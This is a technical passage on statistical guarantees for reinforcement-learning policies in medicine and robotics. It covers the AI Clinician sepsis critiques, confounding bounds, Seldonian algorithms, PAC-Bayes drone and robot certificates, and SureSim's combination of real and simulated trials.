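In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but not for their own. Their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, which is hard to explain if it simply favoured untreated patients. They also showed that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

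The reply shows that the AI policy is not simply the no-drug policy. But a policy that prescribes plenty of drugs can still get its score from milder cases, and a 5% match rate at single steps leaves very few matches over a whole stay. Reporting the published policy's effective sample size, with a comparison of how ill the heavily weighted patients were, would address the objection more directly. Ranking no treatment above normal care is also a serious error for an estimator that the researchers needed for comparing treatment policies.

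Some of the other criticisms were weaker. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the model and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the policy suggested no treatment. But they used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that one patient's case under a different model is little evidence about the original.

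The criticism of four-hour steps does apply to the original. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a dose of the drug, and an algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

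They also reported that their model of the illness simulated a mortality rate of 22.47%, against an actual rate of 22.5%. But that simulation followed the clinicians' policy, for which data are plentiful, so it does not test the model's predictions for patients whose treatment changes.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their learned policy, a random-dose policy and a no-treatment policy, and all three showed the lowest mortality where actual and recommended doses agreed. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality can be low at small dose differences because the patients there were less sick and received little treatment. According to the reply, the original graph also averages the differences over a stay, so a patient who received a litre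 too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

### When severity is missing from the record

Unobserved confounding occurs when something absent from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor may notice that a patient looks much worse than the chart suggests, for example, and hold back a risky treatment. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors can tell them apart, and give the treatment to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. It lowers survival in both groups:

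| Unrecorded severity | Treated | Survival if treated | Untreated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 85% | 100 | 90% |
| Severe | 100 | 40% | 400 | 50% |
| All patients in the records | 500 | 76% | 500 | 58% |

Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 62.5%, compared with 70% for treating no one, even though treatment appears in the records to raise survival by 18 points.

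Importance weighting does not correct this error. Half of all patients with this chart received the treatment, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate for treating everyone is 76%. If the records included severity, the weights would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 for mild cases and 1/0.2 = 5 for severe ones, and the estimate would be the correct 62.5%. Adding a million more patients with the same charts would only narrow the confidence interval around 76%.

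Researchers can measure the size of such errors directly only in a simulator, where they can run the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test on simulated sepsis patients in which both reweighting and a fitted model produced high estimates of a learned policy's performance, but the policy performed poorly when researchers ran it in the simulator.

### Bounds that allow for hidden causes

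Sensitivity analysis calculates how far an estimate could be wrong if hidden causes had a limited influence on doctors' decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) expresses this limit as a number Γ. For two patients with the same recorded history, the odds of receiving a treatment (the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment) may differ by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ = 1, hidden causes have no influence. In the example above, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for mild cases and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for severe ones, so Γ would have to be at least 16.

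The records show that 76% of treated patients survived. What they leave open is how the untreated half would have fared with treatment. For a single decision of this kind, a limit of Γ means that their odds of surviving with treatment could be at most Γ times higher or lower than the odds among the treated. The treated patients' odds are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17. With Γ = 2, the odds for the other half could be as low as 1.58, which is a survival rate of 61%. The lower bound for treating everyone is the average of 76% and 61%, or about 69%. Repeating the calculation for other values of Γ gives these ranges:

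| Assumed limit Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% to 81% | 49% to 66% |
| 5 | 57% to 85% | 40% to 73% |
| 16 | 46% to 87% | 33% to 77% |

The ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.3. Above that, the records are not enough to determine which policy is better. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would calculate correctly but still approve a harmful treatment, because the true influence is much stronger. At Γ = 16 both ranges contain the true values, but they are more than 40 points wide. They would stay that wide even with unlimited data, and a finite sample makes them wider.

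Choosing Γ is a medical judgement. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make the decisions and reporting the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether any unrecorded factor could plausibly have influenced doctors that strongly.

The problem gets much worse when several decisions are made in a row. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether the patient does well and also slightly changes the odds of treatment at every step. Among patients treated at all T steps, the ratio of good to bad outcomes is Γ^(T/2), though it should be 1. Even with Γ = 1.2 and 13 steps, the ratio is about 3.3. About 77% of patients who were always treated would do well, compared with 23% of those who were never treated.

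For this reason they focus on cases where hidden causes affect a single decision. Their sepsis example is the decision to give antibiotics on arrival at the hospital, which an undiagnosed heart condition, for instance, may delay. They assume that later decisions depend only on recorded measurements. In a simulator with a true Γ of 5, they compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. With their method, they correctly found that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder bound, which divides every good outcome by Γ, they could do so only up to 1.75. In the survival example, the cruder bound for treating everyone at Γ = 2 would be 38% instead of 69%.

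The narrower bound depends heavily on the one-decision assumption, which would be hard to defend for fluids and vasopressors because doctors adjust them for days while watching the patient. Namkoong and colleagues also found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few records matched the new policy. Their theorem shows that the calculated bound approaches the correct one as the data grow, but it does not give a confidence level for a particular number of patients.

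### Seldonian algorithms

Even when the estimates are reliable, a single score may hide the outcome that matters most to patients. The policy search from the advertising case, which Thomas also presented in his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), guards only against a low average score. In 2019, he and five colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of unwanted behaviour in the journal *Science*, and named the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

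The user defines each unwanted behaviour as a measurable quantity with a limit, and chooses a δ for each. The algorithm again uses one part of the data to find a single candidate policy and the other part to test it, but the candidate now passes only if the confidence bound on every quantity is within its limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". These limits can be used alongside the requirement on average reward or instead of it.

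The medical example in *Science* was insulin dosing for simulated type 1 diabetes. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but too much can lower it dangerously. A conventional designer would combine both problems into one reward and choose a penalty for each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's present dose settings leave blood sugar too high on 40% of days and dangerously low on 3%, and that new settings would change these to 20% and 5%. If the penalty is 1 point for a high day and 5 for a low day, the new settings reduce the average daily penalty from 0.55 to 0.45, so the algorithm selects them. If the penalty for a low day is 15 points, the new settings raise the average from 0.85 to 0.95, so the algorithm keeps the old ones.

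The user of a Seldonian algorithm can require that dangerously low blood sugar become no more common, with δ = 0.05, and leave the algorithm to reduce high blood sugar within that limit. The user does not need to find the right penalty, because no improvement in high readings can compensate for more frequent lows.

Such a limit can take a long time to certify. By the 3/n rule for zero failures, even a direct trial of the new settings would need about 100 independent days without a dangerous low to show a rate below 3%. Reweighted records from other settings would usually require more. If the data come from doctors' decisions, the test also has the problem of hidden causes. An automatic insulin calculator can avoid this by varying its settings at random within a range that doctors consider safe and logging the probabilities, which would make its records more like Adobe's than an intensive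 care unit's.

### From records to trials

In OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study published in *JAMA* in 2025, researchers used hospital records to learn a policy for when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when norepinephrine, the usual first one, is not enough. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors in the records. Current guidelines suggest starting between about 0.25 and 0.50.

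*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier research would suggest. In pooled randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may not reduce deaths at all. The guide also notes that secondary analyses and observational studies support the view that timing matters, which makes the policy's general direction plausible, though the size of its benefit is uncertain.

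A randomised trial can test earlier treatment even when doctors' reasons for their decisions are unrecorded. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending vasopressin when a patient's norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and recommending it when the dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The recommended threshold depends on where and when a patient starts treatment, not on a doctor's impression of how ill the patient is.

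The trial compares two fixed thresholds. It does not test the OVISS policy, which adapts to each patient and has a median starting dose between the two. A result favouring the low threshold would support earlier treatment in general, but it would not give a lower bound on the learned policy's performance. Establishing that bound would require a trial in which some patients' doctors received the policy's recommendations.

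If the AI Clinician's estimated benefit were real, a small trial could detect it. By the usual normal approximation, about 185 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 16.4% to 8%, with a 5% chance of a false positive. A two-percentage-point reduction, which is much more plausible, would require about 4,000 in each group. Either trial would measure the effect of giving doctors advice they were free to reject. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, stresses that a model can help only if clinicians act on its recommendations. The policy in use is therefore the combination of doctor and software, whereas the estimates from records assume that doctors always, or almost always, follow the software's recommendations.

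That distinction also matters in American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The AI Clinician would have difficulty meeting this condition. Its developers could show which measurements mattered most across all patients, but they agreed with Jeter and colleagues that this did not explain the recommendation for any individual.

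Software outside the exemption may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the highest-risk devices, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, generally with clinical data. The AI Clinician's developers described it in their 2019 reply as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

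## A drone trained against a bound on its crash rate

Robot developers can let a policy fail thousands of times in simulation, so they don't depend on records of other people's decisions. But the policy may do well only on the obstacles or objects it practised with. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2020), which extends a 2018 conference paper, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar derived a guarantee for environments new to the robot. They used it to train policies for a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated robot arm and a small drone.

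The wheeled robot drives at 2.5 metres per second through a walled area with 20 to 40 cylinders. A depth sensor measures distances in 20 directions, and the policy steers away from whatever is close. Each run is scored 1 if the robot hits an obstacle within five seconds and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the crash rate. The guarantee is an upper bound on that rate.

### Environments as training examples

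Statisticians already had theorems that bound a classifier's error on new examples, given its error on the training examples. Majumdar and colleagues reused them by treating each environment as an example, each policy as a classifier, and the cost of a run as the classifier's error. The theorem they chose requires bounded costs and i.i.d. data, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that typical reinforcement learning violates both conditions. Majumdar and colleagues count a whole run as one data point with a cost between 0 and 1, so the steps within a run may depend on one another as long as the environments are independent.

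The theorem belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing any training environments, the developer chooses a prior P₀, which gives every policy a probability. Training produces a posterior P with new probabilities, and in each new environment the robot uses a policy drawn at random from P. The guarantee is still valid if the prior is poor, but it is weaker.

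The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / P₀(i)).

The simplest experiment used 50 policies, each with a prior probability of 1/50. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives a divergence of 0. Spreading the weight evenly over ten policies gives ln 5 ≈ 1.6, and putting it all on one gives ln 50 ≈ 3.9.

### From the divergence to a ceiling

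Let Ĉ be the average cost of P in the N training environments and C its true expected cost. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

KL(Ĉ‖C) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

Ĉ and C are single numbers, so the divergence on the left is between two coins that land heads with those probabilities: Ĉ ln(Ĉ/C) + (1 − Ĉ) ln((1 − Ĉ)/(1 − C)). Everything except C is known, so the ceiling is the largest C that satisfies the inequality.

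Suppose, with invented figures, that P gives equal weight to ten of the 50 policies and that they crash in 8% of runs over 1,000 training environments. At 99% confidence, the right-hand side is (1.61 + 8.75)/1,000 ≈ 0.0104, and the largest C it allows is about 12.5%. A simpler formula adds the square root of half the right-hand side to Ĉ, giving a looser bound of 15.2%.

A developer can search for the posterior with the lowest ceiling and still rely on that ceiling, because the inequality holds for every possible posterior at once. This makes it valid to certify a policy on the data used to choose it, which is normally a mistake, as the first section explained. The KL term raises the ceiling to account for the search. Putting all the weight on one of 50 policies adds ln 50 to the numerator, which has the same effect as dividing δ by 50, much as *InvEvolve* divided δ among its ordering rules.

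Training therefore involves a tradeoff between reducing crashes and keeping the KL term small. In the example, moving from ten policies to the best single one lowers the ceiling only if that policy's crash rate in training is at least about 0.4 percentage points lower. With 100 environments, the difference must be about 1.6 points, so the posterior stays closer to the prior when data are scarce.

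Majumdar and colleagues minimise the simpler formula because standard software can find its best solution when the number of policies is finite. They then report the tighter bound. For neural networks, P is a bell-shaped distribution over each of the network's weights, and training adjusts the centres and widths. A failure measure that is always 0 or 1 doesn't show which small changes would help, so they train on a smoother substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but compute the final bound for actual failures.

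### The guarantees in simulation

For the wheeled robot with 50 policies, the results at 99% confidence were:

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success estimated from 100,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More environments barely improved the robot's driving. What they improved was the guarantee.

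A more flexible set of policies, with ten adjustable numbers, did slightly better when trained on 100 environments, at about 92.5%. But its guarantee was only 77.6%, so a buyer who required a guarantee of 80% would have rejected it and accepted the robot that performed slightly worse. The robot arm, which used a neural network, was trained on 2,000 objects and had a guarantee of 70.6%. It picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, while an otherwise identical network trained without the KL term picked up 78.0%.

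These figures are averages over policies drawn from P. A manufacturer who drew one policy and installed it in every robot would lose the guarantee, because that policy might be worse than average. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for single fixed policies to future work. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) reduces the risk of an unlucky draw by using only controllers whose structure guarantees stability, though a stable controller may still perform poorly.

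A better prior can lower the bound without any more real environments. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) took its prior from policies trained on synthetic environments. For a simulated drone with 980 training environments, this gave an upper bound on cost of 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for an earlier method that used some of the 980 to build a prior. The synthetic environments didn't have to be accurate. The best results came from layouts with 30 obstacles, even though the drone's test layouts had 23.

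For a robot arm that picks up mugs, Agarwal and colleagues built the prior from hollow cylinders and then used 500 digital mugs to compute a guaranteed success rate of 94.6%. On a real arm, 29 of 30 attempts succeeded. Those attempts used only ten mugs, each tried with three policies, so they provide less evidence than 30 different mugs would.

The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports growing use of PAC-Bayes bounds as both certificates and training objectives. A buyer should check which quantity the bound covers. *PAC-DP* (2026) trains robot policies to imitate demonstrations and reports higher success rates on a real arm, but its bound is on the training loss, which measures how well the policy reproduces the demonstrations. A low loss makes success more likely, but the bound doesn't give a success rate.

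### What 20 flights can confirm

The drone was a Parrot Swing, which weighs 75 grams and can take off vertically and fly like an aeroplane. Majumdar and colleagues measured how it responded to steering commands, built a simulator from the measurements, and trained a distribution over 100 policies on 1,000 simulated obstacle layouts. The guaranteed success rate was at least 88.6%, with 99% confidence. They then flew the drone at 2 metres per second among real cylinders in a netted area, where it had to avoid them for five seconds and land safely. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

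Twenty flights are too few to establish a close match between the observed 90% success rate and 88.6%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 72% on the real success rate. A drone with a true rate of 75% would succeed in 18 or more of 20 flights about 9% of the time. If this drone kept succeeding in 90% of flights, it would take well over a thousand flights to raise the lower bound to 88.6%.

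The flights do rule out a badly wrong simulator, since 18 successes would have been almost impossible if the true success rate were 50%. They also show that a simple model of the drone's motion was good enough for this task.

The flights provide little evidence about sensing, because the Swing drone has no sensor for detecting obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore did not test the effects of a real sensor's noise and blind spots.

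The theorem covers the simulated drone flying through new layouts drawn from the simulator's distribution. Extending it to the real drone requires assuming that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one, and simulating more layouts cannot test that assumption. The next section describes how real trials can correct a simulator's estimate.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Majumdar and colleagues also extended the guarantee to environments from a different distribution. Let D be the distribution in training and D′ the distribution in use, and assume that KL(D′‖D) is at most some limit B. Running the policy turns each environment into a crash or a success. This step can only discard information about which distribution the environment came from, so it cannot increase the divergence. If C is the crash rate under D and C′ the crash rate under D′, then

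KL(C′‖C) ≤ B.

Now suppose the ceiling on C is 10% and B is 0.02. The worst possible C′ is the largest solution of

C′ ln(C′/0.10) + (1 − C′) ln((1 − C′)/0.90) ≤ 0.02,

which is about 16.5%. For training, they use a smoother formula that gives a looser figure, 17.9% in this example.

A divergence of 0.02 is small. It allows the share of crowded layouts to rise from 50% in training to 60% in use, with nothing else different. At B = 0.1, the 10% ceiling rises to about 26%.

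In the published test, the wheeled robot trained mostly among thin cylinders and then encountered thicker ones. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate under the new distribution was 80.3%, while the estimated rate was 91.8%. The guarantee is lower because it covers every distribution within the same divergence limit, including the least favourable.

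The researchers knew that the divergence was 0.0819 because they had defined both distributions of cylinder sizes. A company knows its simulator's distribution but not the distribution of its customers' environments. If it could collect enough of those environments to estimate the divergence, it could test the policy on them instead. If customers fly in wind that the simulator never includes, the divergence is infinite, so no value of B is large enough.

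Observations can show that an assumed limit on the divergence is too low. If half of the simulated layouts are crowded and 60% of the real ones are, the full divergence must be at least 0.02, for the same reason that the crash rates cannot differ by more than B. But observations cannot show that the limit is high enough, because the distributions may also differ in ways nobody has measured.

It may be most useful to report the smallest shift that would change the decision, as Namkoong and colleagues recommended for hidden causes in hospital data. The bound on the Swing's crash rate was 11.4%. For a buyer who needs 80% success, the guarantee holds up to a B of about 0.031, which is roughly the shift when the share of crowded layouts rises from 50% to 62%.

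Engineers can often limit a physical disturbance more easily than a divergence. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) calculates a region, or funnel, for each of a vehicle's manoeuvres. The vehicle stays inside the funnel under any disturbance up to a stated size. During training, a manoeuvre counts as successful only if the whole funnel is free of obstacles. For a simulated car on a five-lane highway, ordinary training gave a cost ceiling of 16.66%, but the cost under disturbances was 17.38%. With funnels, the ceiling was 16.23% and the cost under disturbances was 14.44%.

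Cost is the share of ten planned manoeuvres that the car fails to complete before crashing. Gurgen and colleagues interpret their upper bound on the average cost as success in at least 83.77% of new environments, but the bound applies only to the average share of manoeuvres completed. A car that crashes at the last manoeuvre has a cost of 0.1, so the crash rate can be much higher than the average cost.

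### Tasks the policy has never seen

The crash-rate guarantee averages over easy and hard environments. Someone installing a robot in a particular warehouse may care more about whether it will work reliably there. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) bound the share of new tasks on which a finished policy meets a required level of performance. A task here is an environment with its own conditions, such as how slippery the floor is or how much the robot weighs.

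Two things are uncertain. The tester sees only a finite sample of n tasks, and on each of them a finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the policy's true performance. The method works as follows:

1. For each task, compute a lower confidence bound on performance that is wrong with probability at most β. For success or failure, this is the exact binomial bound.
2. Count the tasks whose bound is below the required level. Call this number k.
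3. Choose a number K, and require at least K of the other n − k bounds to be correct.
4. Find the share of bad tasks, ε, that solves

P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K] = δ/(n + 1) − P[fewer than K of the n − k bounds are correct].

The left-hand side is the chance of drawing at most n − K bad tasks if a share ε of all tasks is bad. On the right-hand side, part of the allowance for error covers per-task bounds that may be wrong, and the rest covers the limited sample of tasks. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the tester try every value of K and keep the best result. With confidence 1 − δ, a share of at least 1 − ε of all tasks meets the required level.

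With settings from the paper's experiments (200 tasks, 1,000 runs per task, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01), a task with 950 successes gets a lower bound of about 92% on its success rate. If all 200 tasks had 950 successes and the required success rate was 90%, the best choice would be K = 198, and the certificate would cover about 93% of new tasks. If the tester knew each task's success rate exactly and all 200 tasks passed, the certificate would cover 97.7%. Coverage is lower in the first case because the tester estimates performance from runs and chooses K afterwards.

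Schnitzer and colleagues checked the method on a small grid where the answer is known. A robot has to take five steps without slipping, and each task has its own slip probability p, so the success rate is (1 − p)⁵. They used 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each. For every required success rate, the certified share of tasks that meet it was slightly below the true share. The certificates also held for simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size varied.

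Even on a task that meets the requirement, a single run can fail. For a decision made only once, such as a patient's treatment, the relevant figure is the chance that the next run on a new task succeeds. The standard bounds on that chance require independent pairs of task and run, so only one run per task counts, or 250 of the 250,000 runs in the grid example. Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work, so new tasks must come from the same distribution as the tested tasks.

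### Is a held-out test better?

Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate is a held-out test, which evaluates a finished policy on fresh cases. The same approach would have worked for the wheeled robot. Each simulated run took about a hundredth of a second, so testing one policy in the 100,000 environments that Majumdar and colleagues used to check their guarantee would take under 20 minutes. For the policies trained on 1,000 environments, a crash rate of 8.8% in 100,000 fresh runs gives an exact guarantee of about 91.0% success at 99% confidence, whereas the PAC-Bayes guarantee was 87.9%.

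The case for PAC-Bayes is stronger when environments are scarce, because it can use all of them for both training and certification. Even then, a held-out test can give a bound that is just as tight. Suppose the developer has 1,000 environments, trains on half and tests on the rest. The policies trained on 500 environments crashed about 8.4% of the time. At that rate, the drone would crash in 42 of the 500 test environments, and the exact upper bound on its crash rate would be 11.7%, slightly better than the 12.1% from PAC-Bayes with all 1,000.

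With only 100 environments, four crashes in 50 held-out environments would give a ceiling of 21.5% on the crash rate, compared with 17.8% from PAC-Bayes. The lower PAC-Bayes ceiling was probably partly luck, because the policies must have crashed in less than 5% of training runs to produce it, although their true crash rate was about 8.7%.

Foong and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, compared PAC-Bayes and held-out bounds for classifiers with about 30 examples, using artificial problems simple enough to search for the tightest possible bounds. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a commonly used held-out bound, but the tightest held-out bounds gave better guarantees. Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training, which may make the policy worse in a way the bound doesn't show. This matters most to a developer with a few hundred scanned objects and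 no cheap way to get more.

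## Robot arms judged from few real trials and many simulated ones

The drone in the previous section made 20 real flights, a typical number for robotics because someone has to reset the scene and record the result after every run. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports that most studies base their success rates on only 20 to 40 real trials. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the exact binomial method at 95% confidence gives a lower bound of only 60% on its true success rate. With 32 successes in 40, the lower bound is about 67%.

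### Getting more from a few runs

The exact method is slightly too cautious. After 50 trials, the bound can take only 51 values, one for each possible number of successes, so its chance of being wrong is usually below the permitted 5%. Vincent and colleagues use a less common bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This brings the chance of error to exactly 5%, and the bound has the smallest average shortfall from the true rate of any valid lower bound.

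The ice-pouring robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, for which the exact method gives a lower bound of 2.8% on its success rate. The randomised bound can be anywhere from 2.8% to 4.0%, depending on the random number drawn, and the paper's was 3.5%. But two testers with identical data will report different bounds, and a tester who redraws the random number until the bound looks good loses the guarantee.

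Vincent and colleagues also calculate how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average, using the true rate for which this gap is largest. For 50 runs at 95% confidence, the gap is about 12 percentage points. A team that wants a tighter bound can calculate before testing how many runs it needs.

For graded scores, the standard version of the bound in the first section has a margin of about 19 percentage points with 40 runs. If 4 of the 40 runs scored 0.25 or less, a buyer could be 95% confident that no more than about 29% of future runs will score that low.

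Halving such a margin takes four times as many runs. Simulated runs are easy to collect, but learned policies can be sensitive to small visual differences that people would ignore. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, changing the colours of the can and the floor made a policy that moves cans perform much worse, while recolouring a cube hardly affected a policy that lifts it. A simulator with slightly wrong lighting may therefore give the wrong success rate.

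### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a few real runs to measure the simulator's error. It applies prediction-powered inference, a 2023 statistical technique for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. For example, astronomers can classify a few galaxy images by eye and have a program classify the rest.

The tester draws n + N environments from the distribution of interest and reproduces all of them in simulation. In n of them, chosen at random, the real robot attempts the task too. Let Yᵢ be the real score in environment i, and fᵢ the simulated score. The estimate of expected performance is

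μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ.

The first sum gives the average gap between reality and simulation across the paired environments. The second averages over the environments that exist only in simulation. SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulations in the second average.

Suppose a robot picks up 6 of 10 objects in reality and 8 of the same 10 in simulation, so its real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than its simulated one. In simulation it also picks up 70% of 1,000 other objects. Subtracting the 20 points gives an estimated real success rate of 50%. This is lower than the 60% observed in reality because the robot did better in simulation on the first ten objects than on the others, which suggests that those ten were easier than average.

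The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. Both groups of environments come from the same distribution, so their simulated scores have the same expected value, which cancels:

E[μ̂] = E[Y] − E[f] + E[f] = E[Y].

A useless simulator in which every trial succeeded would give −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, the average of the real trials. But the simulator must stay fixed once the paired runs begin. If an engineer adjusts it until it reproduces those ten results, the measured gap will be too small.

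The quality of the simulator affects how uncertain the estimate is. The variance of μ̂ is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N, and the second term becomes negligible with enough simulated runs. Real trials alone would give Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps when the gap Y − f varies less between environments than the real scores do. A constant error adds no variance. For example, if a simulator scored every environment 0.2 too high, the gap would have zero variance. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ) · Var(Y), so simulation reduces the uncertainty only if ρ is above 0.5.

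### An interval based on betting

To turn the estimate into a confidence interval, SureSim uses a method that Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2024. Imagine a gambler who wants to disprove the claim that the mean score is m. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each trial that the next score, Z, will be above m. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Z − m),

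where λ is the size of the bet. If the mean really is m, the bets are fair and the money does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1, so a gambler who turns one dollar into ten has disproved the claim.

The method tests a fine grid of values of m, betting half a dollar on scores above each value and half a dollar on scores below it. The values it does not reject form the interval. If λ = 1 and every trial scores 0.9, the half dollar bet on scores above m = 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.4 per trial and reaches ten dollars after nine trials. For m = 0.8, the same bet grows by a factor of only 1.1 per trial and takes 32 trials to reach ten dollars.

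The size of each bet may depend on earlier scores but not on the next one. The method bets more when earlier scores have varied little, so it benefits from low variance, which Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account.

### The tests on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the simulation-only environments, they used up to about 2,100 more models from an existing collection. A run earned partial credit if the arm grasped the object but failed to put it in the right place.

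They first tested a diffusion policy, which generates movements by starting from random ones and gradually removing the noise. It had learned from 200 human demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. For each of 60 objects, they separately averaged the scores from five real runs and 100 simulated ones. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7.

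The real runs alone gave a 90% interval 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.160. The researchers calculated that this saved over 25% of the real trials, so matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken roughly 80 real objects instead of 60.

The variances suggest that a larger saving was possible. The real scores had a variance of 0.104 and the gap a variance of 0.054, so in a large sample with unlimited simulation, 60 paired objects would give about as precise an estimate as 116 unpaired ones. The actual saving was probably smaller in part because the guarantee also holds for small samples, which requires the interval to allow for gaps anywhere between −1 and 1, twice the range of the scores.

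The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that the researchers fine-tuned on seven objects. Each of the 60 paired trials used one object in one of four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. Most of this benefit came from the first 500 simulated runs. The researchers also reused their simulated results to mimic up to 50,000 runs. The interval stopped shrinking before 5,000 runs, because only more real trials could reduce the uncertainty about the gap.

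They then dropped the hardest of the four positions, and after that no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. In the other three positions, the robot's real scores averaged 0.98, and their correlation with the simulated scores was −0.05. The variance of the gap was 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores.

This failure also shows that the earlier saving came from separating the hard position from the easy ones, since the simulator could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. The published averages imply a mean real score of about 0.35 in the hard position. Differences between positions would then account for about 0.075 of the total variance of 0.138, whereas the simulator removed only 0.048. A tester could remove the whole 0.075 without a simulator by running exactly a quarter of the real trials in each position, but would then need an interval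 formula designed for that plan.

The experiments also did not strictly satisfy the assumption that all environments come from one distribution. The additional 3D models were not sampled from the same collection as the toy kitchen items, although the researchers removed types of object that had no real counterpart. In simulation, π0 scored 0.82 on the models of real objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, so the combined estimate is about 0.78, compared with 0.825 for the real trials. If the additional objects are harder, 0.78 does not describe the robot's performance on the real collection. Badithela and colleagues say that the proper solution is a large library of real objects with matching 3D models, which does not yet exist.

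Nobody knows a real robot's true success rate, so the researchers tested the intervals using one simulator in place of the real robot and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. They also used artificial data with a known mean. SureSim's intervals contained the true mean at least as often as guaranteed. A competing method, control variates, sets the simulator's weight from the observed correlation. Its intervals were sometimes narrower, but in some of those cases they missed the true mean too often.

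### Stopping a comparison early

A tester can check the gambler's money after every trial because the limit on the chance of reaching 1/α applies to the whole game. Testing repeatedly until a policy passes therefore doesn't raise the chance of a lucky pass above that limit.

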